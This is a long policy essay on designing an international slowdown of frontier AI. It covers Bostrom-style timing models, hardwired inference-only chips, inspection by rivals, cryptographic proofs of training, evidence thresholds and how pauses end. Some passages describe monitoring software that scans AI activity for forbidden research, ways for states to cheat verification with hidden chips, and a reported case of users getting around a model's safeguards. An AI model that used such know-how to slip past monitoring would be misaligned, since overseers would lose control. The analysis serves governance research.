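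## How moral assumptions change the weight of these hazards

The survival model leaves out catastrophes from which humanity recovers, but how much those catastrophes matter depends partly on whose lives count. A person-affecting view counts only people who already exist, while an impersonal view also counts everyone who might live in the future.

### War, tyranny and a permanent ban

Enforcement could lead to a war that kills a quarter of humanity but allows recovery, to a lasting world tyranny, or to a permanent ban on advanced AI. The table compares the loss from each with the loss from extinction.

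For existing people, it uses Bostrom's assumption that the average person has 40 years left, but would have about 1,400 if a safe superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. For the impersonal view, it assumes purely for illustration that the future could hold a million times as many people as are alive now. The tyranny halves everyone's quality of life but still uses superintelligence to prolong their lives.

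| Outcome | Loss to existing people | Loss counting all future people |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 100% | 100% |
| War that kills a quarter of humanity, then full recovery | 25% | 0.000025% |
| Permanent world tyranny | 50% | 50% |
| Permanent ban on advanced AI | 97% | From almost nothing to almost 100% |

Existing people could lose more than 25 per cent from the war. If it delayed superintelligence by 20 years, many survivors would die of ordinary causes before it arrived, and the loss would be about 54 per cent. In an online discussion of his paper, Bostrom says that a big nuclear war could be devastating on a person-affecting view even if humanity eventually recovered. On the impersonal view, the deaths matter very little compared with the size of the future, and the main question is whether recovery is certain. A 1 per cent chance that the survivors never rebuild would matter 40,000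 times as much as the deaths.

A permanent ban would leave existing people with 40 years instead of 1,400, so on these assumptions it is almost four times as bad for them as the war. That ranking depends on superintelligence extending life enormously. If it added only 20 years, the ban would shorten their remaining lives by a third. On the impersonal view, the harm from a ban depends on what people could achieve without superintelligence. With a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would last 1,000 years on average, far less than the millions of years it might otherwise have. But if people could make the world safe by other means and live well, they might lose little.

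The figures for tyranny are the least reliable. If the rulers also kept the ban on AI, existing people would lose nearly 99 per cent. Life under them might be worse than death. The loss would then exceed 100 per cent, and longer lives would increase it. Bostrom's model excludes this possibility because it gives life a positive value before and after superintelligence. One commenter objected that whoever controlled a superintelligence might keep large numbers of people in inescapable servitude. Another replied that once machines did everything better, the masters would have no economic use for servants but might still be cruel.

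How long the tyranny lasts matters too. For people with 40 years left, a century of tyranny is as bad as permanent tyranny. On the impersonal view, a tyranny that collapsed after 1,000 years would affect only a thousandth of a million-year future. Another commenter doubted that totalitarian rule would last very long without superintelligence, and so saw no need to hurry for the sake of future generations.

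### Disputes over who counts

Critics of the person-affecting view point out that, by its logic, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on even a slim chance of living for centuries. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, also objected that existing people want not only long and pleasant lives for themselves but also happy children and a world that doesn't end, so those wishes should have some weight even if only existing people count.

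Even a little concern for later generations can greatly lengthen the best delay. One reader of Bostrom's paper reran his model assuming that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for future generations. With a launch risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grew from eight months to 11 years. The extra time would cut the risk at launch from about 19 to 6 per cent.

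It is uncertain whether people would agree to that sacrifice. Another commenter cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. People may care far more about their living children than about distant descendants.

Some critics of the impersonal view doubt that creating more happy people is good in itself, especially while existing people are suffering. The view can also justify terrible acts for tiny reductions in risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom recalls a claim from Bostrom's earlier work that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 times as much as a million lives. In a 2016 book, Haggstrom wrote that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking such reasoning literally.

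On the table's assumptions, an impersonal planner would accept a war that killed two billion people if doing so cut the risk of extinction by slightly more than 0.000025 percentage points. A government that reasoned this way could excuse almost any air strike on a data centre if it was confident that any resulting war would not spread or prevent recovery.

### A timing model for people alive now

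Bostrom's 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view and looks for the launch date that gives existing people the longest expected lives. Their yearly death rate before launch is *m*₀, or 1/40, and after a successful launch it falls to *m*₁, or 1/1,400. As in the survival model, launch risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*. The expected number of remaining years with a launch after *T* years is

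*E*(*T*) = [1 − exp(−*m*₀*T*)] / *m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*T*) × [1 − *p*₀ exp(−*rT*)] / *m*₁.

The first part counts the years that people live while waiting. The second is the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, multiplied by the 1,400 years that follow. The delay that maximises the total is

best delay = (1 / *r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If launch risk is 50 per cent today and *r* is 0.1, this gives

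10 × ln(0.5 × 0.125 / 0.0243) ≈ 9.5 years.

If enforcing the delay adds a 0.4 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, the death rate before launch rises from 2.5 to 2.9 per cent, and the best delay falls to 8.2 years. In the survival model, with a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, the same added risk shortens the best delay from 39 years to 24.

| Hazard of waiting before enforcement | Best delay without enforcement hazard | Best delay with 0.4% a year added | Launch risk accepted, without and with |
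|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year (ordinary mortality) | 9.5 years | 8.2 years | 19% and 22% |
| 1.25% a year (mortality halved) | 15.6 years | 13.1 years | 10% and 14% |
| 0.1% a year (survival model) | 39 years | 24 years | 1% and 5% |

Enforcement adds the same danger in every row, but the proportional increase differs greatly. In both models, the best delay depends on the benefit of safer AI and the total hazard of waiting. At this rate of safety progress, each doubling of that hazard shortens the best delay by roughly six or seven years. The person-affecting model includes ordinary deaths, which already give a strong reason to hurry, so enforcement raises the hazard by only about a sixth, from 2.5 to 2.9 per cent. The survival model excludes those deaths because other people will be born, so without enforcement the best delay can last decades. Enforcement raises the hazard in this model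 fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, and becomes the main danger of waiting.

The middle row shows what would happen if medicine halved the death rate before anyone launched superintelligence. Fewer people would die during each year of waiting, so the best delay would be longer, but enforcement would shorten it by 2.6 years instead of 1.2.

In Bostrom's model, a 0.4 per cent yearly chance that the ban becomes permanent reduces the best delay to 8.3 years, almost the same effect as an equal yearly chance of everyone dying. This is because under a permanent ban, existing people would live only their remaining 40 years and lose the extra years AI could have given them.

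The survival model includes only existential wars, while the person-affecting model also includes deaths in wars that humanity recovers from. In the earlier chain of events, the yearly chance of nuclear war was 0.1 per cent and one such war in 20 was existential, so the survival model includes a yearly risk of 0.005 per cent. If those existential wars kill everyone and the others kill a quarter of humanity, each person's yearly chance of dying rises by 0.029 percentage points, almost six times the survival model's figure. Yet the risk of war shortens the delay by only about a month in the person-affecting model, compared with six months in the survival model.

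The person-affecting planner still has to consider war. If launch risk today is only 20 per cent, the best delay for existing people is about three and a half months, and it adds less than two months to a life expectancy of 1,120 years. A one-in-2,000 chance that imposing the delay would start a war that killed a quarter of humanity would cancel that gain. In the survival model, the same launch risk supports a 30-year pause, and the war would not count against that pause.

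Bostrom also considers a version in which safety research speeds up once developers have a system that is ready to deploy, because they can then study the system itself. He sums up the best approach in this version as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best pause often comes when the system is ready and lasts from a few months to a few years, and it can be worth speeding up development beforehand to reach that stage sooner.

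### Discounting and risk aversion

The calculations so far count a year of life in the distant future the same as a year now. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a doubling of the quality of life after launch, and risk aversion. The next table adds these one at a time for a launch risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, slightly faster than in the example above. The last column gives the highest launch risk worth accepting if the only alternative were a permanent ban.

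| Assumptions | Best delay | Highest risk worth accepting to avoid a permanent ban |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 9.4 years | 97% |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 44% |
| Discounting, and life twice as good after launch | 6.7 years | 72% |
| Discounting, better life and risk aversion | 8.4 years | 61% |

Discounting makes the centuries after launch less valuable, but the danger of dying soon counts almost as much as before. It therefore favours a longer delay, unless life after launch would be so much better that impatient people want it sooner. Risk aversion means that an extra ten years matter more to someone who would otherwise have 30 than to someone who would have 1,390. This makes the planner somewhat more cautious. Bostrom bases his measure of risk aversion on research into how people value length of life.

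These adjustments change the best length of delay by only a few years, but they greatly reduce the loss from a permanent ban. Discounting alone cuts that loss from 97 to 44 per cent of what existing people could have had. Discounting would have an even larger effect on the impersonal view, because at 3 per cent a year a life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a life today, and later lives count for even less.

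### A few long lives against many ordinary ones

The main objection to the model starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that launch risk could stand for the share of humanity expected to die at launch. A reader imagined a launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and let the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. The average would be

0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years,

slightly more than the 40 years people can expect without AI, so the simplest version of the model favours the launch. Most people would call it an atrocity. The reader added that a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is even worse for anyone who cares about future generations, because 3 per cent of humanity could at least rebuild.

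Bostrom replied that the simple model shows when life expectancy rises but doesn't determine what risk is acceptable. He said that deliberately killing some people to benefit others might be worse than allowing a technology to proceed, even if the totals were the same. Choosing the victims by lottery would give everyone an equal chance but still leave their lives very unequal. He added that his later models account for the declining value of extra years. But this adjustment alone lowers the cut-off only from 97 to about 93 per cent, so the objection still applies to any model that adds up years of life without regard to who gets them.

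The same addition makes a permanent ban look worse than a war that kills a quarter of humanity. Someone who thinks it matters most that people reach about 70, and that later years add little, would rank the war as worse. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and rejects it, arguing that old age seems less valuable mainly because it now brings illness and loss. He may be right about healthy people who want to go on living, but that doesn't show whether their extra centuries could justify other people's early deaths.

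Bostrom's broader defence is that he is examining one moral view in isolation. He says he does not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete account, but thinks it may form part of a better one. He adds that complicated ethical questions may require analysing "one element at a time". Haggstrom calls the paper's statement of its limits a kind of "deniability clause", because readers may take the results as advice to hurry. Bostrom's defence is reasonable for a philosophical exercise, but a government would have to combine the result with other values before setting policy.

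Haggstrom also complains that the paper leaves out consent. He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's people before building superintelligence. The same requirement applies to enforcers, since people living near a bombed data centre, or under a ban that their government never joined, would not have agreed to those risks either.

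## Designing a slowdown to reduce enforcement hazards

Most measures that reduce one enforcement hazard increase another. Inspectors with more access make fewer mistakes but learn more secrets. A pause with a fixed end date is less likely to become permanent but may end before AI is safe. Designers of a slowdown therefore have to decide which hazards to accept.

### Training, research or chips

A limit on training alone intrudes least on ordinary life, because people can go on using existing models. But the chips that answer customers' questions can usually train new models too. Inspectors must keep checking what the chips are doing, which leads to false alarms, and a government that leaves the agreement can switch them to training at once. With a million H100s working together, it would finish a 10^26 FLOP run in

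10^26 / (10^6 × 4 × 10^14) = 250,000 seconds,

or about three days. In practice it would take longer, but probably not long enough for much diplomacy.

Limits on research would slow the gains in efficiency that let smaller sites do dangerous work. Barnett thinks governments would need some of these limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. Enforcing them would mean more surveillance of people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that would read every prompt, answer and use of tools on monitored chips to catch AI systems doing forbidden research. This software would scan everybody's conversations but still miss research on hidden chips, and running a model takes relatively few chips.

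The wording of a rule also affects how easily officials can abuse it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that rules based on risk assessments are vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government, because such assessments are subjective. A limit on the share of its compute that a company may use for research leaves officials less room to favour friends or punish critics.

### The hardwired pause

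Controls on chip production could reduce the need to monitor every machine. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain it in an interview with Nautilus and, with the economist Barry Eichengreen, summarise it in Mint.

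The proposal depends on the difference between training a model and running one (inference). During training, a chip passes data through the model, works out how each weight (a number that stores some of what the model has learned) contributed to the model's errors, and adjusts the weights. During inference, it only reads and applies the weights. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) points out that generating text takes little arithmetic but a lot of memory, while mainstream AI chips have the opposite balance. A chipmaker can therefore leave out much of what training requires and still sell a chip that runs models efficiently.

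In the most extreme design, the weights of one model are built into the chip's wiring, so nobody can change them. The newsletter *AI baked into silicon* reports that the company Taalas can adapt its chip to a new model in about two months by altering two of roughly 100 metal layers. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by researchers at Chinese institutions including the chipmaker Cambricon, proposes a similar design. Few customers now want a chip that is tied to one model, because better models appear so often, but a pause would remove that drawback.

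Under the plan, governments would stop factories from making chips that can train frontier models. They would register the chips already in use and check that nobody was training with them. As factories produced more inference-only chips, which might run only approved models, owners would retire the training-capable ones. Some could remain in "scientific preserves", where an international body would oversee openly declared research.

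This plan would reduce several hazards. An inference-only chip gives inspectors little reason to suspect training, and it is of little use to a government that wants to break out. Training chips would not pile up during the pause, and factories would need time to start making them again, so other countries would have some warning of a restart. But the plan would require tight control of chip factories, which could worsen disputes over Taiwan. Someone would also have to decide which models to approve, and a government could use that power against its opponents. The Mint article warns that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists. Critics of freezes in general raise a similar concern in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026).

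The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other has done so. Fithian says imposing a pause on an unwilling superpower would be much harder. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for a while and might interest China by doing so.

It also assumes that cheating requires an enormous scale. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced public model, took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. But if training efficiency tripled every year, the same training run would take two chips after ten years. If the pause cut the yearly gain to 1.7x, the run would still take about 500. The Mint article accepts that the length of the pause depends on these gains. Ten years therefore looks too long unless the shortage of training chips nearly stops progress in algorithms, or governments restrict research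 as well.

The count of existing chips could also be incomplete. Fithian is confident in it because chips are expensive and leave a paper trail, and American businesses report them to the tax authorities to claim deductions. Barnett points out that smugglers don't report theirs. Missing 1 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's estimate would leave about 200,000 uncounted, twice Fithian's minimum for Astra. This danger would be greatest in the early years, because hidden chips would wear out and their owners would struggle to replace them.

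Few critics appear to have responded to the proposal, but research on inference raises another difficulty. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord discusses how developers can use inference in training. For example, a model can spend a long time working out good answers, which then become training data for its successor. Barnett adds that a sufficiently capable model could find better algorithms through inference alone. Someone cheating with a few training chips could therefore get a lot of help from legal inference chips. Restricting those chips to approved models would prevent this only if regulators refused to approve any model that was good at AI research.

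### An early or a late pause

A hardwired pause would need years of preparation, which is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's case for a brief pause once a system is nearly ready to deploy. Enforcement of a brief pause would last only months or a few years, leaving less time for a war to start or for a surveillance system to become permanent. An early pause would use up political support and run all the risks of enforcement while the dangerous systems were still hypothetical.

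Barnett argues for acting early, because some mistakes are almost impossible to undo. Governments could recover if someone learned to fool their chip monitors, or if a state refused inspections but later allowed them, but they could not make researchers forget a better algorithm. A government also could not easily prove that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, since the weights of the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte. Nobody can be sure when this point of no return will arrive.

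Invented figures can illustrate the possible downside of delaying a pause. Suppose that training a catastrophic model would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, and that efficiency improves threefold a year before a pause and 1.7-fold a year during one. The table shows the situation five years from now.

| | Pause starts now | Pause starts in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Years of enforcement so far | 5 | 2 |
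| Compute needed for the catastrophic model | 7 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| H100s needed to train it in 100 days | 204,000 | 37,000 |

The early pause, unlike the late one, keeps the forbidden training run too large for a hidden site, which Koopmanschap and Barten think could hold 10,000 to 100,000 chips. But it also exposes the world to enforcement hazards for two and a half times as long. If those hazards are large each year, Bostrom's short pause could still be safer.

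Gan finds another danger in waiting when only the leading country slows down. He models two rules: a ceiling on monthly risk, and a requirement that companies use older models in their AI research. The second resembles Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days. Each rule makes the leader's own AI safer, but slows the leader mainly at the end, when AI is most capable, so a follower that keeps racing can catch up. In his model, the worldwide chance of catastrophe rises from 80 per cent to 97 per cent under the ceiling and 87 per cent under the older-model rule. If the leader instead devotes 5 per cent of its compute to capability research and 25 per cent to safety throughout, the chance falls to 41 per cent. All these figures are based on the AI Futures Project's high estimate of the danger.

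Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate with China. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The early pause would give negotiators more time but use up some of the American lead before anyone knew whether a deal was possible.

A less drastic approach is to prepare early and impose the limits later. Fortune (2026) and IFP report that in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose developing verification technology now and deciding in advance which results from automated AI research would justify slowing down. They also want to avoid creating an agency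 that is likely to be misused.

A chip registry set up now would answer part of Barnett's argument. It would make a later pause much easier to enforce, and it wouldn't restrict anyone's research. But it wouldn't stop algorithms from improving, and countries that expected a pause might stockpile chips before they had to register them.

### Inspectors and confidential inspection

The most thorough inspections would rely on inspectors from the rival country. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a plan in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and computing records, but not change anything. They could probably verify detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing research on their own, but they would also learn most of what a spy would want to know.

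Other inspectors would be less intrusive but easier to doubt. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that governments could introduce in about a year to check where chips are, who uses them and for what. The American export control agency, the exporters themselves or accredited independent auditors could do the checking. China would be unlikely to trust the American agency, and exporters have a financial reason not to find problems. The auditors would be more credible if both governments chose them and no company or government could dismiss them on its own.

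Inspectors can also reduce the risk of espionage by asking narrower questions. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims that a party might prove separately, including how much compute it used and whether it applied particular safety tests. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a cryptographic proof of training.

The operator divides its declared work into short segments and records a digital fingerprint of each. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the underlying data, but doesn't reveal the data. The operator hands over the fingerprints before it knows which segments the inspectors will choose. Inspectors then pick some at random. A sealed computer that both sides have examined reruns those segments inside the data centre and reports only whether the results match.

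If a fraction *f* of the segments are false, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 5 per cent are false, 60 checks will catch the operator about 95 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent are false, 60 checks will succeed 45 per cent of the time, and inspectors would need about 300 to reach 95 per cent.

This method confirms that declared work is genuine, but it cannot find an undeclared data centre. Inspectors must also know how many chips the site has to tell whether the declared work accounts for all of them. Different chips can produce slightly different results from the same calculation, so the rules must allow small mismatches without letting a cheat exploit them. Establishing trust in the sealed computer may be the hardest part. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed similar equipment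 that could confirm the presence of weapons plutonium without revealing a warhead's design. They built prototypes, but the governments never put the system into use.

### How much evidence to require

An agreement can require stronger evidence for more harmful responses. Suppose that a response does harm *F* if the suspect is innocent and brings a benefit *B* if it is guilty. If *q* is the probability of guilt, the response is worthwhile only when

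*q* > *F* / (*B* + *F*).

The values below are invented, but they show why one standard of proof can't suit every response.

| Response | Harm if innocent | Benefit if guilty | Probability of guilt required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private question | 1 | 30 | 3% |
| Cutting fast links between groups of chips | 15 | 60 | 20% |
| Closing the site | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Restarting one's own training | 140 | 60 | 70% |
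| Air strike | 1,900 | 100 | 95% |

The second response works because large training runs need thousands of chips to constantly exchange results, while a small group of chips can usually run a model by itself. The site could keep serving most of its customers, and engineers could restore the links within hours if the suspicion proved wrong.

The parties should require a second check before any serious response to a suspected violation, and that check should fail for different reasons from the first. If a sensor raises an alarm, for example, they could rerun the declared work. The parties should agree in advance which checks count, so that an accuser cannot keep adding checks until one seems suspicious.

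Governments sometimes act before the evidence is public. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday and took it offline by Friday, after the US Commerce Department privately sent the company a letter restricting foreign access to the model. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the apparent cause was a report that users could get around the model's safeguards, but the reasons remained unclear. A rival state could see a secret decision made on such uncertain grounds as an attack on its industry.

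### Settling a dispute

When the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting strategic weapons in 1972, they created the Standing Consultative Commission, a permanent body in which officials and technical experts discussed questions about compliance in private. When American intelligence found new Soviet silos that might have held forbidden missiles, the Soviets explained that they were launch control centres, and American analysts later accepted this. The Soviets complained about shelters that hid American missile silos from satellites, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller.

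The commission could not settle every dispute. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty on missile defences. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking satellites and admitted the violation only in 1989. Neither side attacked, and the treaty survived.

An AI commission could work in a similar way. Independent experts could report their findings to both leaders without a vote, which would avoid the veto in MIRI's draft. Each government would keep the right to decide how to respond. The reports would make it harder to misrepresent an honest mistake as cheating, or to excuse cheating as a mistake, though they would not force a violator to comply.

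The new US–China incident channel could handle the first contact. It would be more reliable if technical staff also used it for routine matters, such as announcing maintenance, so that a message would not automatically be taken as an accusation. Either side could still refuse to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call with its defence minister.

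Careful procedures also take time. In Gan's main example, the agreement is worth monitoring for 19 months. That falls to about 15 months if a country needs one month to respond after a violation comes to light, and to 11 if it needs two. The response he considers is restarting one's own AI development, which is much less likely than an air strike to cause a nuclear war but brings back the dangers of a race.

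The threat to restart is therefore least credible when AI is thought most dangerous. If Gan uses the AI Futures Project's risk estimates instead of his own lower ones, a leader that discovers cheating in the first six months would rather stay paused than restart and face an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a cheat would know this. Safety research later in the pause makes a restart less dangerous and the threat more credible, but the shrinking time to respond then becomes a problem again, so the agreement is workable only between about months 6 and 10. Governments could first use lesser penalties, such as stopping chip deliveries, though these might not deter a country that expected superintelligence to make it dominant.

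Negotiators can allow time for a slow procedure by lengthening the time a breakout would take. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran set its limits so that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb. *AI Breakout Time* proposes an AI pause based on the same approach, with a threshold that officials can adjust. To keep a 10^26 FLOP run at least a year away, a country could have no more than about 7,900 H100s outside monitoring. If efficiency tripled in a year, the limit would fall to about 2,600. This limit does not cover a government that expels the inspectors and uses its monitored chips, unless those chips cannot be used for training.

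### A suspicious data centre

Suppose that in the second year of a US–China pause, monitors flag a Chinese data centre with 20,000 chips. The operator has declared that the site is running an approved model. If one site in 1,000 cheats and the monitors have the error rates used earlier, there is an 8 per cent chance that this one is cheating. That justifies a private question, so American officials send one through the incident channel. China replies that the model has been processing unusually long documents.

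On day 4, a check of network traffic also flags the site. The two checks sometimes make the same mistake, and a site wrongly flagged by the first has a 10 per cent chance of failing the second. The probability of guilt is now 45 per cent. Under the agreed rules, the operator cuts the fast links between groups of chips but keeps serving customers.

On day 9, the commission's experts ask for the site's records. China refuses because the armed forces use part of the building. Guilty parties refuse 90 per cent of the time and honest ones 60 per cent, so the probability of a violation rises to 55 per cent. This is the most dangerous moment, because the 45 per cent chance that China is complying is slightly below the 47 per cent needed for peace in the earlier example of preventive war.

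The rules now allow the commission to ask for the site to close, but the commission lets China choose between closure and a sealed rerun. China chooses the rerun, which reveals no military data. Inspectors select 60 segments, and all of them match. An honest site would pass this test 95 per cent of the time, while a site where 5 per cent of the records were false would pass 4.6 per cent of the time. This result lowers the probability of guilt to about 6 per cent. A second random sample reduces it to 0.3 per cent.

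On day 21 the operator restores the links. Engineers add long documents to the monitor's examples of permitted work, so the same alarm is less likely to recur. Neither government has a public accusation to retract.

If the site had been breaking the agreement, it could have used at most 420,000 chip-days in the three weeks, about 3 per cent of what Fithian estimates Astra took. An agreement with a limit near today's frontier leaves time for such an investigation. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the site could have broken the ban in 35 hours, before the second check. A very low limit therefore pressures governments to act on weak evidence.

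The story is optimistic in assuming that China accepts the rerun. If China had refused, the commission would have asked it to close the site, and a second refusal might have led the United States to stop chip deliveries and eventually restart its own training. The procedure would then have only delayed the breakdown, but it would still have given both leaders several weeks and a shared record of the facts.

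### Ending the limits

How easily a pause becomes permanent depends partly on what happens if governments do nothing. Suppose that each year, each of two governments has an 80 per cent chance of wanting the pause to continue, independently of the other. If the pause expires unless both vote to renew it, the chance that it is still in force after ten votes is

(0.8 × 0.8)^10 ≈ 1 per cent.

If it continues until both vote to end it, the chance is

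(1 − 0.2 × 0.2)^10 ≈ 66 per cent.

The governments want the same things in both cases. Automatic expiry protects strongly against a permanent ban, but it would often end a useful pause too soon. Voting every three years would raise the first figure to about 26 per cent.

A fixed end date also limits what a secret project can gain. In Gan's model, once the pause has less time left than the follower needs to catch up, the leader will restart before a cheating follower can overtake it. This protection disappears if everyone expects the pause to be renewed.

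The alternative is to end a pause when AI is safe enough. *Coordinated Pausing* suggested in 2023 that developers stop whenever one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability, and resume once they have analysed it and taken adequate precautions. Anthropic has set a similar condition and will extend its current delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A company under commercial pressure is unlikely to extend a pause indefinitely. An international regulator would face much less pressure to end one, so its pauses need a final date after which only new legislation or a new treaty could continue them.

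Dividing authority would make abuse harder. One agency could run the monitors without the power to punish anyone, courts could approve access to private records, and legislatures could vote on renewals. Existing rules often don't specify who can order a halt. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of forty laws and other instruments, finds no provision for halting AI in the voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September. Divided authority would also slow enforcement, and a violator could gain months while courts and agencies argued.

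Limits on hardware make the end of a pause less abrupt and keep cheating difficult for longer. In Gan's example, an agreement remains workable for 19 months if compute doubles every six months, but only 11 if it doubles every three. If compute did not grow at all, the follower would need as long to catch up at the end of the pause as at the beginning. Verified safety research in both countries also extends the 19 months to about 25, because it makes cooperation more valuable to each.

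Finally, regulators could lift the limits in steps. They might triple the permitted training compute every six months and test the resulting models before each increase. A 970-fold overhang would then take a little over three years to use up, or longer if hardware and algorithms kept improving. Each increase should go ahead automatically unless the tests reveal a problem that the agreement defined in advance. Otherwise, regulators could postpone at every step. Adjustable limits inside the chips, the subject of *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), might let regulators do this without replacing hardware. But whoever controlled the settings could also slow down the computers in a rival's hospitals and banks.

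The table sets out the main trade-offs.

| Choice | Option | Hazard it lowers | Hazard it raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Training only | Surveillance of people | Overhang, breakout and false alarms |
| Scope | Research as well | Dangerous training at small, hidden sites | Surveillance and lock-in |
| Scope | Chip production as well | Overhang and breakout | Crises over chips, and control over which models people may use |
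| Timing | Early | Hidden projects that inspectors cannot find | Longer exposure to war and lock-in |
| Timing | Late | Lock-in, because the pause is shorter | Breakout, and mistakes in a hurried start |
| Inspectors | From the rival state | Undetected cheating | Espionage and sabotage |
| Inspectors | Sealed, automatic checks | Espionage | Disputes over whether the equipment is honest |
| Evidence | Act on one alarm | Breakout before anyone responds | False accusations and escalation |
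| Evidence | Require independent checks | False accusations | Slow responses to real cheating |
| Response | Restart one's own training | Nuclear war | A dangerous race |
| Response | Armed force | Cheating, if the threat is believable | Nuclear war |
| Ending | Automatic expiry | Permanent bans and lock-in | A premature or sudden restart |
| Ending | Staged lifting after tests | Sudden jumps in capability | Endless postponement |
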